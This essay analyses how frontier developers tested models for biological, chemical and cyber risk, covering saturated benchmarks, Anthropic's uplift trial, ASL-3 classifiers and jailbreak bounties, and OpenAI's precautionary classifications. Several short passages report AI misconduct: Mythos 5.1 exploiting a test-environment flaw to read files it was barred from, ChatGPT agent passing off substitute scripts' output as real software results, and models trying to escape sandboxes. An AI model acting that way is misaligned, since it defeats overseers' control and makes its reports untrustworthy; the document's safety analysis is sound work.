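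The finding about saturation is solid for public benchmarks but does not extend to companies' private tests. Developers disclosed so little about those tests that Ho and Berg felt they could do little more than trust the results, and they noted that a company has an incentive to test too lightly or report too little. They also could not compare companies on private tests. For example, they did not know how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, although the two companies' models were about equally capable overall.

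### The cyber tests

Because Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, it used its cyber tests to follow progress and decide on safeguards case by case. The main public test was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises from four hacking competitions. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82 per cent of them on an average attempt, up from 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 solved 93 per cent, and it solved all of them when given 30 attempts at each. Opus 4.6 also scored 66 per cent in a single attempt on CyberGym, in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real open-source software.

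Anthropic concluded that it "can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression", but its figures do not quite support the claim that every cyber test was saturated. A third of CyberGym remained unsolved. Opus 4.6 solved 16 of the company's own 18 cryptography exercises and five of seven that required taking control of insecure software. Anthropic thought a model would probably need at least that last ability to give meaningful help in cyber operations.

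Anthropic had better reasons to distrust its tests than the scores themselves. Its staff saw Opus 4.6 show abilities in internal use that the tests did not capture, including some they had not expected so soon. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, spent a week with Opus 4.6 and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Progress was also abrupt on Anthropic's network exercises, which involve several connected machines and which the company regards as a key indicator of catastrophic risk. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to solve one of them without assistance, and three months later Opus 4.6 solved them all.

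In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench exercise at the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter of the model's system card. Anthropic no longer considered the benchmark informative enough. The summary lists scores of 89 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 100 per cent for Opus 4.6, both higher than Anthropic had reported before. The company ran a slightly different selection of exercises each time, which may explain some of the difference and makes small changes in score between reports unreliable.

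The security company Armadin had reached the same view earlier. Its co-founder David Slater told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 it considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Anthropic's results are consistent with it.

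| Test | Line or human reference | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 22.1% | Sonnet 3.7 already above the line | Opus 4.5: 47.7%; Mythos 5.1: 58% |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Opus 4: three of four | Opus 4.5: three of four |
| WMDP | No published line | Not applicable | Largely saturated by June 2025 |
| Creative biology | No line; biologists with doctorates, 14% | Sonnet 3.7: 41% | Opus 4.6: 60.3% |
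| Computational biology, six tasks | A lower bound for each | Opus 4: clearly below on four | Opus 4.6: above on all six |
| Cybench, one attempt | No line | Sonnet 4.5: 60% | Opus 4.6: 93% |

### Why models passed so quickly

The commentator Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model passes every test for a property, its developer should either presume the model has it or admit that better tests were needed. Anthropic in effect chose the second answer, writing that saturation did not indicate harm. The tests fell short for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

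Several of the rule-out lines were based on human scores. A human average is easy to measure and explain, but it has no fixed relation to the ability that defines a threshold. On the VCT it also produced a low line, because the questions were so hard that even specialists got most of them wrong. A virologist who scores 22 per cent can usually also handle equipment, notice contamination and judge when to start again, while a model that scores 58 per cent has shown only that it can answer the questions. Anthropic could have raised the line, but it had no way to find out what a model at CBRN-3 would score.

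Models can also pass because they have already seen the answers. Test material often appears online and ends up in training data, and Anthropic acknowledged that removing it "is not an exact science". In the computational biology tasks, Anthropic found that models could sometimes get very high scores by searching the literature or remembering it, without doing the analysis. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that developers can cause a similar problem by training models to do well on a benchmark instead of improving the underlying skill.

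Leaked answers make a rule-out test more prone to false alarms than to false reassurance, because they help harmless models pass. Whether a remembered answer matters depends on the threat. Anthropic discounted such answers in the computational tasks because it was concerned with new pathogens, for which a model would have no answers to remember, but recall could help someone trying to make a known weapon. Leaks are less likely to explain the VCT scores, because the test's writers chose questions whose answers people could not look up.

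The format of a test also affects the result. On the same material, models do worse when they must select every correct statement than when they choose a single answer or write one out. Developers used many closed-ended questions partly because they are easy to grade and allow comparisons between companies. But *BioTIER* (2026) describes existing biosecurity benchmarks as often small or narrow, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that researchers often have not established whether accuracy on written tasks predicts success in a laboratory. Some developers test only part of a benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, covers only 107 of the 279 VCT questions, those that do not need images, and warns against treating the result as a score on the whole test.

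Open-ended questions avoid some of these problems but are harder to grade. Anthropic used 33 of them about biological weapons and had outside experts grade the answers by hand. It set the threshold at matching or beating human experts on more than 80 per cent of the questions. Both Claude 4 models beat the experts on 17, one fewer than two older models had. Anthropic put little trust in the result because the human grading was unreliable.

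A test result can depend as much on the number of attempts allowed as on the questions. A model that solves an exercise once in ten tries on average has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in thirty, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96. Counting the best of many attempts makes sense when an attacker can see which one worked. This is often possible in cyberattacks, where failed attempts may also have few consequences. For the creative biology questions, Anthropic used the average instead, because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. Taking the best of 30 answers to each question would have raised Opus 4's score from 45 to 81 per cent.

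Finally, models improve during the long time it takes to build a good test. The human scores for the creative biology questions arrived too late to be used as a threshold. A similar delay affected a bioinformatics test that Anthropic used in November 2025. Experts had completed only some of the tasks when Opus 4.5 was tested, and on those tasks they averaged 62.3 per cent while the model scored 73.2 per cent. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as quoted by Axios, observed that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

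Time pressure also affects how developers run the tests. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for evaluating the model and to analyse the results. A model with hidden goals could in principle use this access to distort the results. Anthropic found no evidence of such goals and did not consider the risk significant for this model, but it expected the problem to grow.

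### Replacement tests in 2026

Under its rewritten policy, Anthropic assesses models against two new thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons and closely resembles CBRN-3. CB-2 covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic still runs the VCT for CB-1, but it already treats its strongest models as having reached that threshold, so the score now has little effect on the assessment. It also plans to retire its test of evading DNA screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic doubted that the test showed whether a design would work, because the automatic grading could reject valid approaches and accept useless ones.

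For CB-2, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on two automated tests. In the first, a model must predict how RNA sequences behave and design new ones. Dyno had given this challenge to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, so Anthropic could compare the models with strong human results that predated their tests. The second compares a model with specialised software at predicting the properties of viral protein shells.

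The RNA test may underestimate models. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the units of text it processes, which would cost a customer about 50 dollars. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. It agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2, but criticised the company for introducing no new automated test for that threshold since 28 May 2026 and for relying heavily on the judgment of a few experts.

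Other new biology tests may saturate as the old ones did. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, includes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. It is more relevant to weapons risk than LAB-Bench, but it still tests knowledge, and its human reference score again comes from experts answering questions in their own specialities. On BioMysteryBench, a test of ordinary computational biology, Opus 4.6 had already exceeded the human baseline in February. Some of its questions are difficult even for experts, and *Five Things* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview solved about 30 per cent of those. Such questions can still measure further progress, but a human average can't serve as the threshold between safe and dangerous models.

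Cyber testers have moved towards more realistic tasks. In June 2026, the testing company Irregular released a benchmark in which models carry out parts of an attack, such as reaching a restricted network, and the companies Wiz and Vals AI have been developing similar ones. By September, Anthropic was reporting results on four tests that were not in its February suite: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so those tests could still distinguish between strong models.

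Slater told Axios that the next tests should cover longer attacks in environments that resemble real company systems, and should measure how much effort and money an attack takes. He thought testers were still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. More realism also makes testing riskier, because models increasingly try to break out of the isolated systems testers run them in. Anthropic said that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. The company rated the incident as low in severity.

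Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Its biology results had again improved modestly, and Anthropic again placed it below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear how high a score would have changed it.

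## The decision on Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Opus 4 was the first model it had released with the stronger protections. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and was taking a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not clearly rule this out. Several of the question sets were already saturated, so the most important evidence came from an uplift trial, two long virology tasks and experts who had spent days questioning the models.

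### Preparation before the results

Anthropic started moving towards ASL-3 well before it finished testing Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if nobody had yet shown that the model needed them. Sonnet 3.7 had improved on proxy tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them.

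The test results alone therefore did not trigger the activation of ASL-3. They mattered more for deciding whether Sonnet 4 could stay at ASL-2, which required Anthropic to rule out CBRN-3, and whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4. Given the policy's burden of proof, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 by the day of release unless it could produce better evidence of safety. In its announcement, however, Anthropic presented ASL-3 as a choice, noting that its policy allows it to use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

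Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu with the model's help (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He added, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and said it might return the model to ASL-2.

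### The uplift trial

In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. Those with Claude could use its extended reasoning mode and its research tool, but got no hints on how to use them. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the main steps of acquisition.

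The control group scored 25 ± 13 per cent on average. Participants with Opus 4 scored 63 ± 13 per cent, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 42 ± 11 per cent. Anthropic reported uplifts of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, which differ slightly from the ratios of the rounded averages. Sonnet 3.7's uplift from an earlier round was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric.

Few other companies had comparable evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

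Anthropic's threshold for acceptable risk was an uplift of 2.8 times, or a score of 70 per cent when the control group averages 25 per cent. The Opus 4 group scored seven points below that. Under a strict application of the threshold, the trial would have been evidence that the model was safe, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

### Why a result below the line did not clear the model

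With such small groups, the trial could not measure uplift precisely. Anthropic did not explain what its ± figures represent. Suppose that they are standard errors, meaning the typical error in each group's average, and that the errors in the two groups are independent. The relative error of a ratio is then approximately the square root of the sum of the squared relative errors:

- Opus 4 group: 13/63 ≈ 0.21
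- control group: 13/25 = 0.52
- ratio: √(0.21² + 0.52²) ≈ 0.56

The rounded averages give an uplift ratio of 2.52, with a standard error of 56 per cent, or about 1.4. One standard error either side of the estimate therefore runs from about 1.1, where the model barely helps, to about 3.9, which is far above the 2.8 limit for acceptable risk. On these figures alone, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, there is roughly a two in five chance that the true uplift exceeds 2.8.

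The formula is crude when the error in the control average is half as large as the average. Doing the calculation on logarithms, which suits ratios better, gives a range of about 1.4 to 4.4. The ± figures might instead describe the spread among individual participants, not the error in the averages. With around nine people per group, the averages would then be about three times as precise, and the range would narrow to about 2.0 to 3.0. All three ranges include 2.8, so Anthropic's refusal to treat the result as a rule-out is justified under each of these readings.

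Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group. If its average had been 22.5 per cent instead of 25, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been exactly 2.8. In a group of eight to ten, one participant scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have caused that change. The trial gives better evidence that Opus 4 helped at all than of how much it helped. The 38-point gap between the two groups is about twice its standard error on the first reading, and more than twice on the others.

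### An upper line that nobody could reach

The upper line, which would mean significant additional risk, is an uplift of five, but five times a control score of 25 per cent is 125 per cent. Ho and Berg pointed out that this makes sense only if scores can go above 100 per cent, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Other readers of the system card raised the same objection online. An Anthropic employee replied that the company measured uplift in many ways and knew that this metric behaved a little oddly near its maximum.

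Anthropic's alternative criterion for significant risk, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, does not solve the problem. Ho and Berg suggested that raw uplift might be the difference between the assisted and control scores, divided by the assisted score. A fivefold uplift always gives 0.8 on that formula, so the two criteria would be equivalent. Ho and Berg thought that simply subtracting the control score from the assisted score would be more natural. With a control average of 25 per cent and a perfect assisted score, both formulas give 0.75, just below the threshold.

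If scores stop at 100 per cent, the highest possible uplift in this trial was four. An uplift of five would have required the control group to average 20 per cent or less. The trial could have helped to rule out CBRN-3, but it could not have confirmed it, however well the model performed. Measuring uplift as a ratio has this drawback whenever people score fairly well without the model.

Ho and Berg also could not tell where Anthropic's two thresholds had come from, and the company had not published the grading rubric. Publishing the rubric might help an attacker, but they did not think this risk could explain all of the missing information, since the range of possible scores would be hard to misuse.

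### Evidence that pointed in different directions

The other biology results did not settle the matter. Some were worrying for Opus 4, while others suggested that it still lacked important abilities.

| Evidence | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
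| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Same as task 1 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA screening | A viable design that escapes screening, for at least one pathogen | None | None |
| Questioning by Deloitte's experts | No fixed line | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, but too little to increase harm |

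The clearest warning came from the virology tasks, where Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one and in the upper part of the middle zone on the other. Anthropic said these results made it more concerned, but it did not conclude that the model had reached CBRN-3. One reason for restraint was that both scores credit the model with its best work over five attempts, and a novice might not know which attempt to trust. Another was that the improvement over Sonnet 3.7 came mainly from designing molecular sequences, and less from writing laboratory protocols.

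Opus 4 fell ten questions short of the threshold on the weapons knowledge questions, but this offers limited reassurance because the threshold was very high. A model that beats experts on 17 of 33 questions is performing about as well as they do, and CBRN-3 concerns help for people who know far less. Anthropic had collected answers from people with general science degrees, people with degrees in the field and people with doctorates in it. It treated the model as a stand-in for a novice with AI assistance, and a novice who equalled the experts on half of the questions could already have gained a great deal. Stein-Perlman's complaint about absurd thresholds also covered this one.

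Deloitte's experts thought Opus 4 gave more accurate and complete answers than earlier models on some parts of acquiring a weapon, but did poorly on other important parts. Several outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. These reports can reveal abilities that a fixed question set misses, but they are hard for outsiders to weigh because Anthropic published only brief summaries and the experts did not use a common standard.

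Every participant in the uplift trial, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical failure, so a plan can score 63 per cent on the rubric and still not work. The model's own errors in the Deloitte sessions would also have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic's later essay *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. The failures are some evidence of safety, but a real attacker could spend longer than two days finding and correcting mistakes. On the other hand, a written plan leaves out the laboratory work, where an attacker could fail in many more ways.

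Together, these results make it plausible, but do not show, that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice. Under Anthropic's burden of proof, that was enough to require ASL-3. Ho and Berg agreed with the outcome, though they noted that one could call the company's process rather opaque.

Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 was below CBRN-4, the threshold for ASL-4. Besides the automated tests, it relied on a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity who spent two days discussing weapons design with versions of the model that had no safeguards. The specialist found that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place, but was about as capable as a comparable version of Sonnet 3.7. One person's judgment is a narrow basis for a conclusion about state weapons programmes, though this one was consistent with the model's low scores on most computational biology tasks.

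Anthropic did not run its own tests for chemical risks and instead drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks and shared only general results with Anthropic, which did not publish them.

### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on both virology tasks. Scores in that range do not rule out CBRN-3 and mean that further evaluation is needed, yet Anthropic concluded that the model was below the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic explained in the system card that Sonnet 4 remained "below our rule-in threshold" on these tasks. This was true, but the policy required evidence that the model was sufficiently far below the capability threshold, and a score below the rule-in threshold does not provide that evidence.

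Anthropic also had evidence from Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 was also close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53. If the ± figures are standard errors, the simple formula gives Sonnet 4 a range of about 0.7 to 2.7, just below the line of 2.8, but the calculation on logarithms gives 0.9 to 3.0, which crosses it. If the figures describe the spread among participants, the range is about 1.4 to 2.0, well below the line. The trial therefore supports treating Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 differently, but how strongly depends on what the ± figures mean, which Anthropic did not publish.

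In the trial, the company had also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released version. This is a problem for a rule-out, because it probably made the model look safer than it was. The company planned further analysis and testing but did not expect the results to change its decision.

Much of the argument compared Sonnet 4 with Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman objected that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still have dangerous capabilities. He also complained that Anthropic mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is more useful, since Anthropic had already judged that model to be below CBRN-3. But the comparison can be no more reliable than that judgment, and Sonnet 3.7 had shown some uplift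 in human trials and beaten the experts' average on the virology questions.

Anthropic's two reports also describe Sonnet 4 differently. The system card says the model remained below the thresholds of concern, whereas Anthropic's report on ASL-3 says its improvements "did not approach" them. "Did not approach" is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.635 on a task where only scores below 0.50 counted as a rule-out. The evidence that Sonnet 4 was less dangerous than Opus 4 is fairly good, but the evidence that it was far below the threshold is much weaker.

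### What ASL-3 switched on

The most important new safeguard was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of its models into prohibited uses, uses that could be legitimate but touch on the threat, and clearly acceptable uses. The company then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them.

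The classifiers are mainly a defence against universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its restrictions, and a universal one works reliably across many requests. Experts had told Anthropic that making a weapon takes a long time and that an attacker would need to consult the model repeatedly, so a jailbreak that extracts a single answer would be of little use. Anthropic also worried less about jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, because the weakened model is unlikely to help an attacker much.

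Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed and added ways of finding them. Slower monitoring systems check conversations afterwards, when they can use more computing power but can no longer stop an answer. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a bounty programme pays researchers who report them. Perrigo reported that the programme had found one universal jailbreak by the time of release. Anthropic fixed it and awarded its discoverer $25,000. The company can fix a jailbreak by having a language model write many variations of it and training a classifier to block them, which it expected to take days to weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocking for legitimate research.

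In an early test on simple, plainly harmful requests, Anthropic found that Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 98.76 per cent with them. The safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic repeated the biology requests. But these were single requests, and a determined attacker would keep trying different approaches.

The security half of ASL-3 included more than 100 new controls to protect the model's weights. Anthropic singled out limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, a hypothetical one-terabyte set of weights would take more than eleven days to copy. The limits were still preliminary in May 2025, and Anthropic hoped eventually to set them low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

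Employees who need access to the weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their access expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. About 5.2 per cent of employees worked on security or related areas, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent expected under the policy. In 2024, Anthropic said that around 8 per cent worked in "security-adjacent areas".

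### What the new protections left out

Although the threshold covers all CBRN weapons, the classifiers initially covered only biological ones. Soon after the release, the research group FAR AI reported finding a universal jailbreak in six hours of testing. Anthropic staff replied that the jailbreak concerned chemical weapons, which the strongest protections were not meant to stop. This reply defends the classifiers' record on biological weapons, but it also shows how much of the CBRN threshold they did not yet cover.

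Even within biology, Anthropic kept its safeguards narrow to avoid obstructing legitimate users. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was concentrating on weapons that might cause a pandemic and was not trying to block every weapon that could kill people. Anthropic says the measures also do not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only in particular cases, or to hide commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

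The ASL-3 security standard does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. The company reasoned that such attackers would gain little from a model below CBRN-4, because they can already do harm without it. The ASL-4 rule-out therefore matters to the security argument too. If Opus 4 could help a state programme, Anthropic would have left the model's weights exposed to the attackers with the most to gain from them.

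Anthropic had described the activation as provisional, but the protections remained in place. In September 2025, it still applied the classifiers only to the Opus 4 family and still called this a precaution.

### Whether Anthropic had weakened its commitments

Critics argued that Anthropic had made ASL-3 easier to reach by changing its promises beforehand. One complaint concerned the first version of its policy, from 2023, in which the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, it had still not specified ASL-4 safeguards. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was out of date because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic staff also denied that ASL-4 was undefined. The current policy set out the capability thresholds above ASL-3, and the company had tested Opus 4 against them before release.

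The staff were right about the thresholds, but the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the newer policy did not contain. Anthropic had withdrawn that part of the commitment before it came due, and had explained the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in its main summary of revisions. Although this is different from secretly breaking a promise, it means the 2023 commitment did not achieve its purpose, which was to ensure that the next set of safeguards was outlined before the company needed the current one.

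The second complaint concerned theft by employees. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, pointed out that Anthropic had changed its security standard on 14 May, eight days before it announced ASL-3. The standard no longer required protection against employees who had any access to systems that process model weights. Greenblatt welcomed the new safeguards but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that the company could meet its own requirements.

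Anthropic called the change minor and classed such employees as "sophisticated" insiders. That definition is broad. The version reproduced in Anthropic's ASL-3 report covers anyone who has permanent access or can request temporary access. The rule requiring a second person's approval still gives some protection against a lone thief in this group, but Anthropic no longer promised to solve the problem at ASL-3. The timing also led to suspicions that the company had not met the old standard, which would have mattered because its policy requires ASL-3 security as soon as it can no longer rule out the need for it. The change does not by itself prove a violation, and outsiders had no way to check whether one had occurred.

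Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams. A later essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the cloud companies whose computers hold Claude's weights, and that Anthropic was unlikely to be able to stop them. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did not cover this threat, as the revision of 14 May made clear. Defenders of the essay answered that the revision excluded only certain "insiders", a word that would normally mean Anthropic's own staff and perhaps its contractors, not employees of another company.

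That disagreement depends on the wording of a document that Anthropic itself writes, revises and interprets. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But as Perrigo noted when Opus 4 came out, no regulator judged whether the company was complying, and the only outside penalty for a breach was damage to its reputation.

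## Precautionary activation as a decision rule

A developer that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a capability threshold still has to decide which safeguards to apply. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced it within the next three months. All three companies' decisions fit a simple rule. A developer should apply safeguards when *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*, where *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* is the harm the safeguards would avert if it has, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards.

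Suppose the safeguards, if needed, would avert harm worth 100 units. If they cost 1 unit, a 1 per cent chance that they are needed is enough to justify them. If they cost 50, the chance must be at least 50 per cent. Suppose also that the developer's experts can only place the chance between 5 and 60 per cent.

| Cost of safeguards | Chance needed | What to do if the chance is between 5% and 60% |
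|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Apply them |
| 10 | 10% | Unclear without a better estimate |
| 50 | 50% | Unclear without a better estimate |

The developer can decide whether to use the cheapest safeguards from a very rough estimate, because the whole range lies above 1 per cent. For more expensive safeguards, it has to find out where in the range the model falls, which the saturated tests could no longer establish. The rule can therefore replace precise measurement only while safeguards are ready and cheap. Readiness matters because a company that has yet to build its safeguards also faces months of delay.

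The rule also shows how saturation can make a test useless for deciding whether to apply safeguards. In the earlier worked example, a model that failed a good rule-out test had a 0.6 per cent chance of being dangerous, low enough to do without safeguards even at a cost of 1. With the saturated test, the chance was at least 5.3 per cent whatever the result, so at the same cost the developer would apply safeguards without needing to run the test.

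*H* covers only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the model could do. Suppose half of the attackers the safeguards would have stopped can switch to an equally capable model from another company. *H* then falls from 100 to 50. Safeguards that cost 1 now break even at a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, up from 1 per cent, but safeguards that cost 50 break even only if the model is certain to be dangerous.

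Nobody knows the real values of these quantities. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) considers thresholds based on the likelihood and severity of harm, and concludes that they measure risk directly but are hard to apply reliably. Anyone who sets *H* high enough can also justify almost any safeguard. OpenAI and Google explained their decisions in words, and the rule is best read as a way to check whether their reasons are consistent.

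### OpenAI's forecast and ChatGPT agent

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), OpenAI argued for acting on incomplete evidence. It expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. It acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but thought the stakes justified preparing anyway.

By then, OpenAI had put early versions of the safeguards on models it considered below High, such as o3. Monitors block answers that look unsafe and send suspicious activity to automated reviewers and, when necessary, to people. OpenAI can suspend accounts and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Running these systems early let the company improve them and fix problems in its human review. OpenAI also found that few people were suited to red-teaming, because those who are good at getting around safeguards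 usually cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists have no experience attacking models. For the most sophisticated tests, it formed teams from both groups.

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been close to High, and that several recent improvements could together carry a model over the threshold even though each might look minor. Anthropic had warned of the same cumulative effect in May.

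The tests themselves gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Reference score | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage, like o3 with browsing |
| 350 questions on troubleshooting virology | Human average, 40% | Above the average, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert, 42%; expert consensus, 54% | Best of the models tested, but below both |
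| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert, 63%; expert consensus, 80% | Between the two |
| Ten search-heavy questions from SecureBio's World-Class Biology | o3, 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |

The virology questions could not rule out dangerous capability, because even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average. The protocol questions could still have counted as evidence of safety. OpenAI had previously reported 43 per cent for o3, just above the median expert, but the score dropped after the company removed more of the answers the model could find online. ChatGPT agent also scored below the median expert. A developer that relied on this test alone would have concluded that ChatGPT agent was below the threshold, but OpenAI weighed the result with its other evidence and treated the model as above it.

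SecureBio's testers, who used a helpful-only version of the agent, found it better than o3 at tasks that involve finding and combining many sources, and about as capable on other tasks. They thought this strength would be particularly useful to a malicious user. The agent also made mistakes that would hinder such a user. When it could not install some protein-design software, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the software's results. Partway through the testing, the agent began to answer after a single short step of reasoning instead of a long chain of searches, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Those low scores probably reflect a change in the product more than a limit of the model.

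OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model. Their average rating of its success was about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skills and judgment, and the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

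This evidence does not establish that ChatGPT agent had reached the High threshold, which concerns novices. The clearest gains were for people with more training, and on many tasks the agent only matched o3, which OpenAI had left below the threshold. But the results make it hard to argue that the chance was below a few per cent, and with most of the safeguards already in operation, a few per cent was enough to justify precautionary activation. By the same reasoning o3 needed safeguards too, and OpenAI had given it early versions of them before making the formal classification.

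### From High to Critical

In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again because the company could not rule the capability out. According to TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*, GPT-5.5 Instant later became the first model in OpenAI's faster Instant line to be treated as High in both areas.

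On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it likewise could not rule out Critical capability, the next level up, in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. The company tightened security, began monitoring all internal use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

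Less than four weeks later, OpenAI had positive evidence. Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on it, Astra found two other, unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In sessions led by experts, it also escaped the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results nearly match the wording of the Critical threshold, so they serve as a rule-in.

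Direct testing can settle a precautionary classification in cybersecurity because testers can let a model attack real software in an isolated environment. In biology, nobody can responsibly test whether a novice with a model could make a weapon, so a developer may have to leave a classification unresolved for much longer unless it finds indirect evidence that it trusts.

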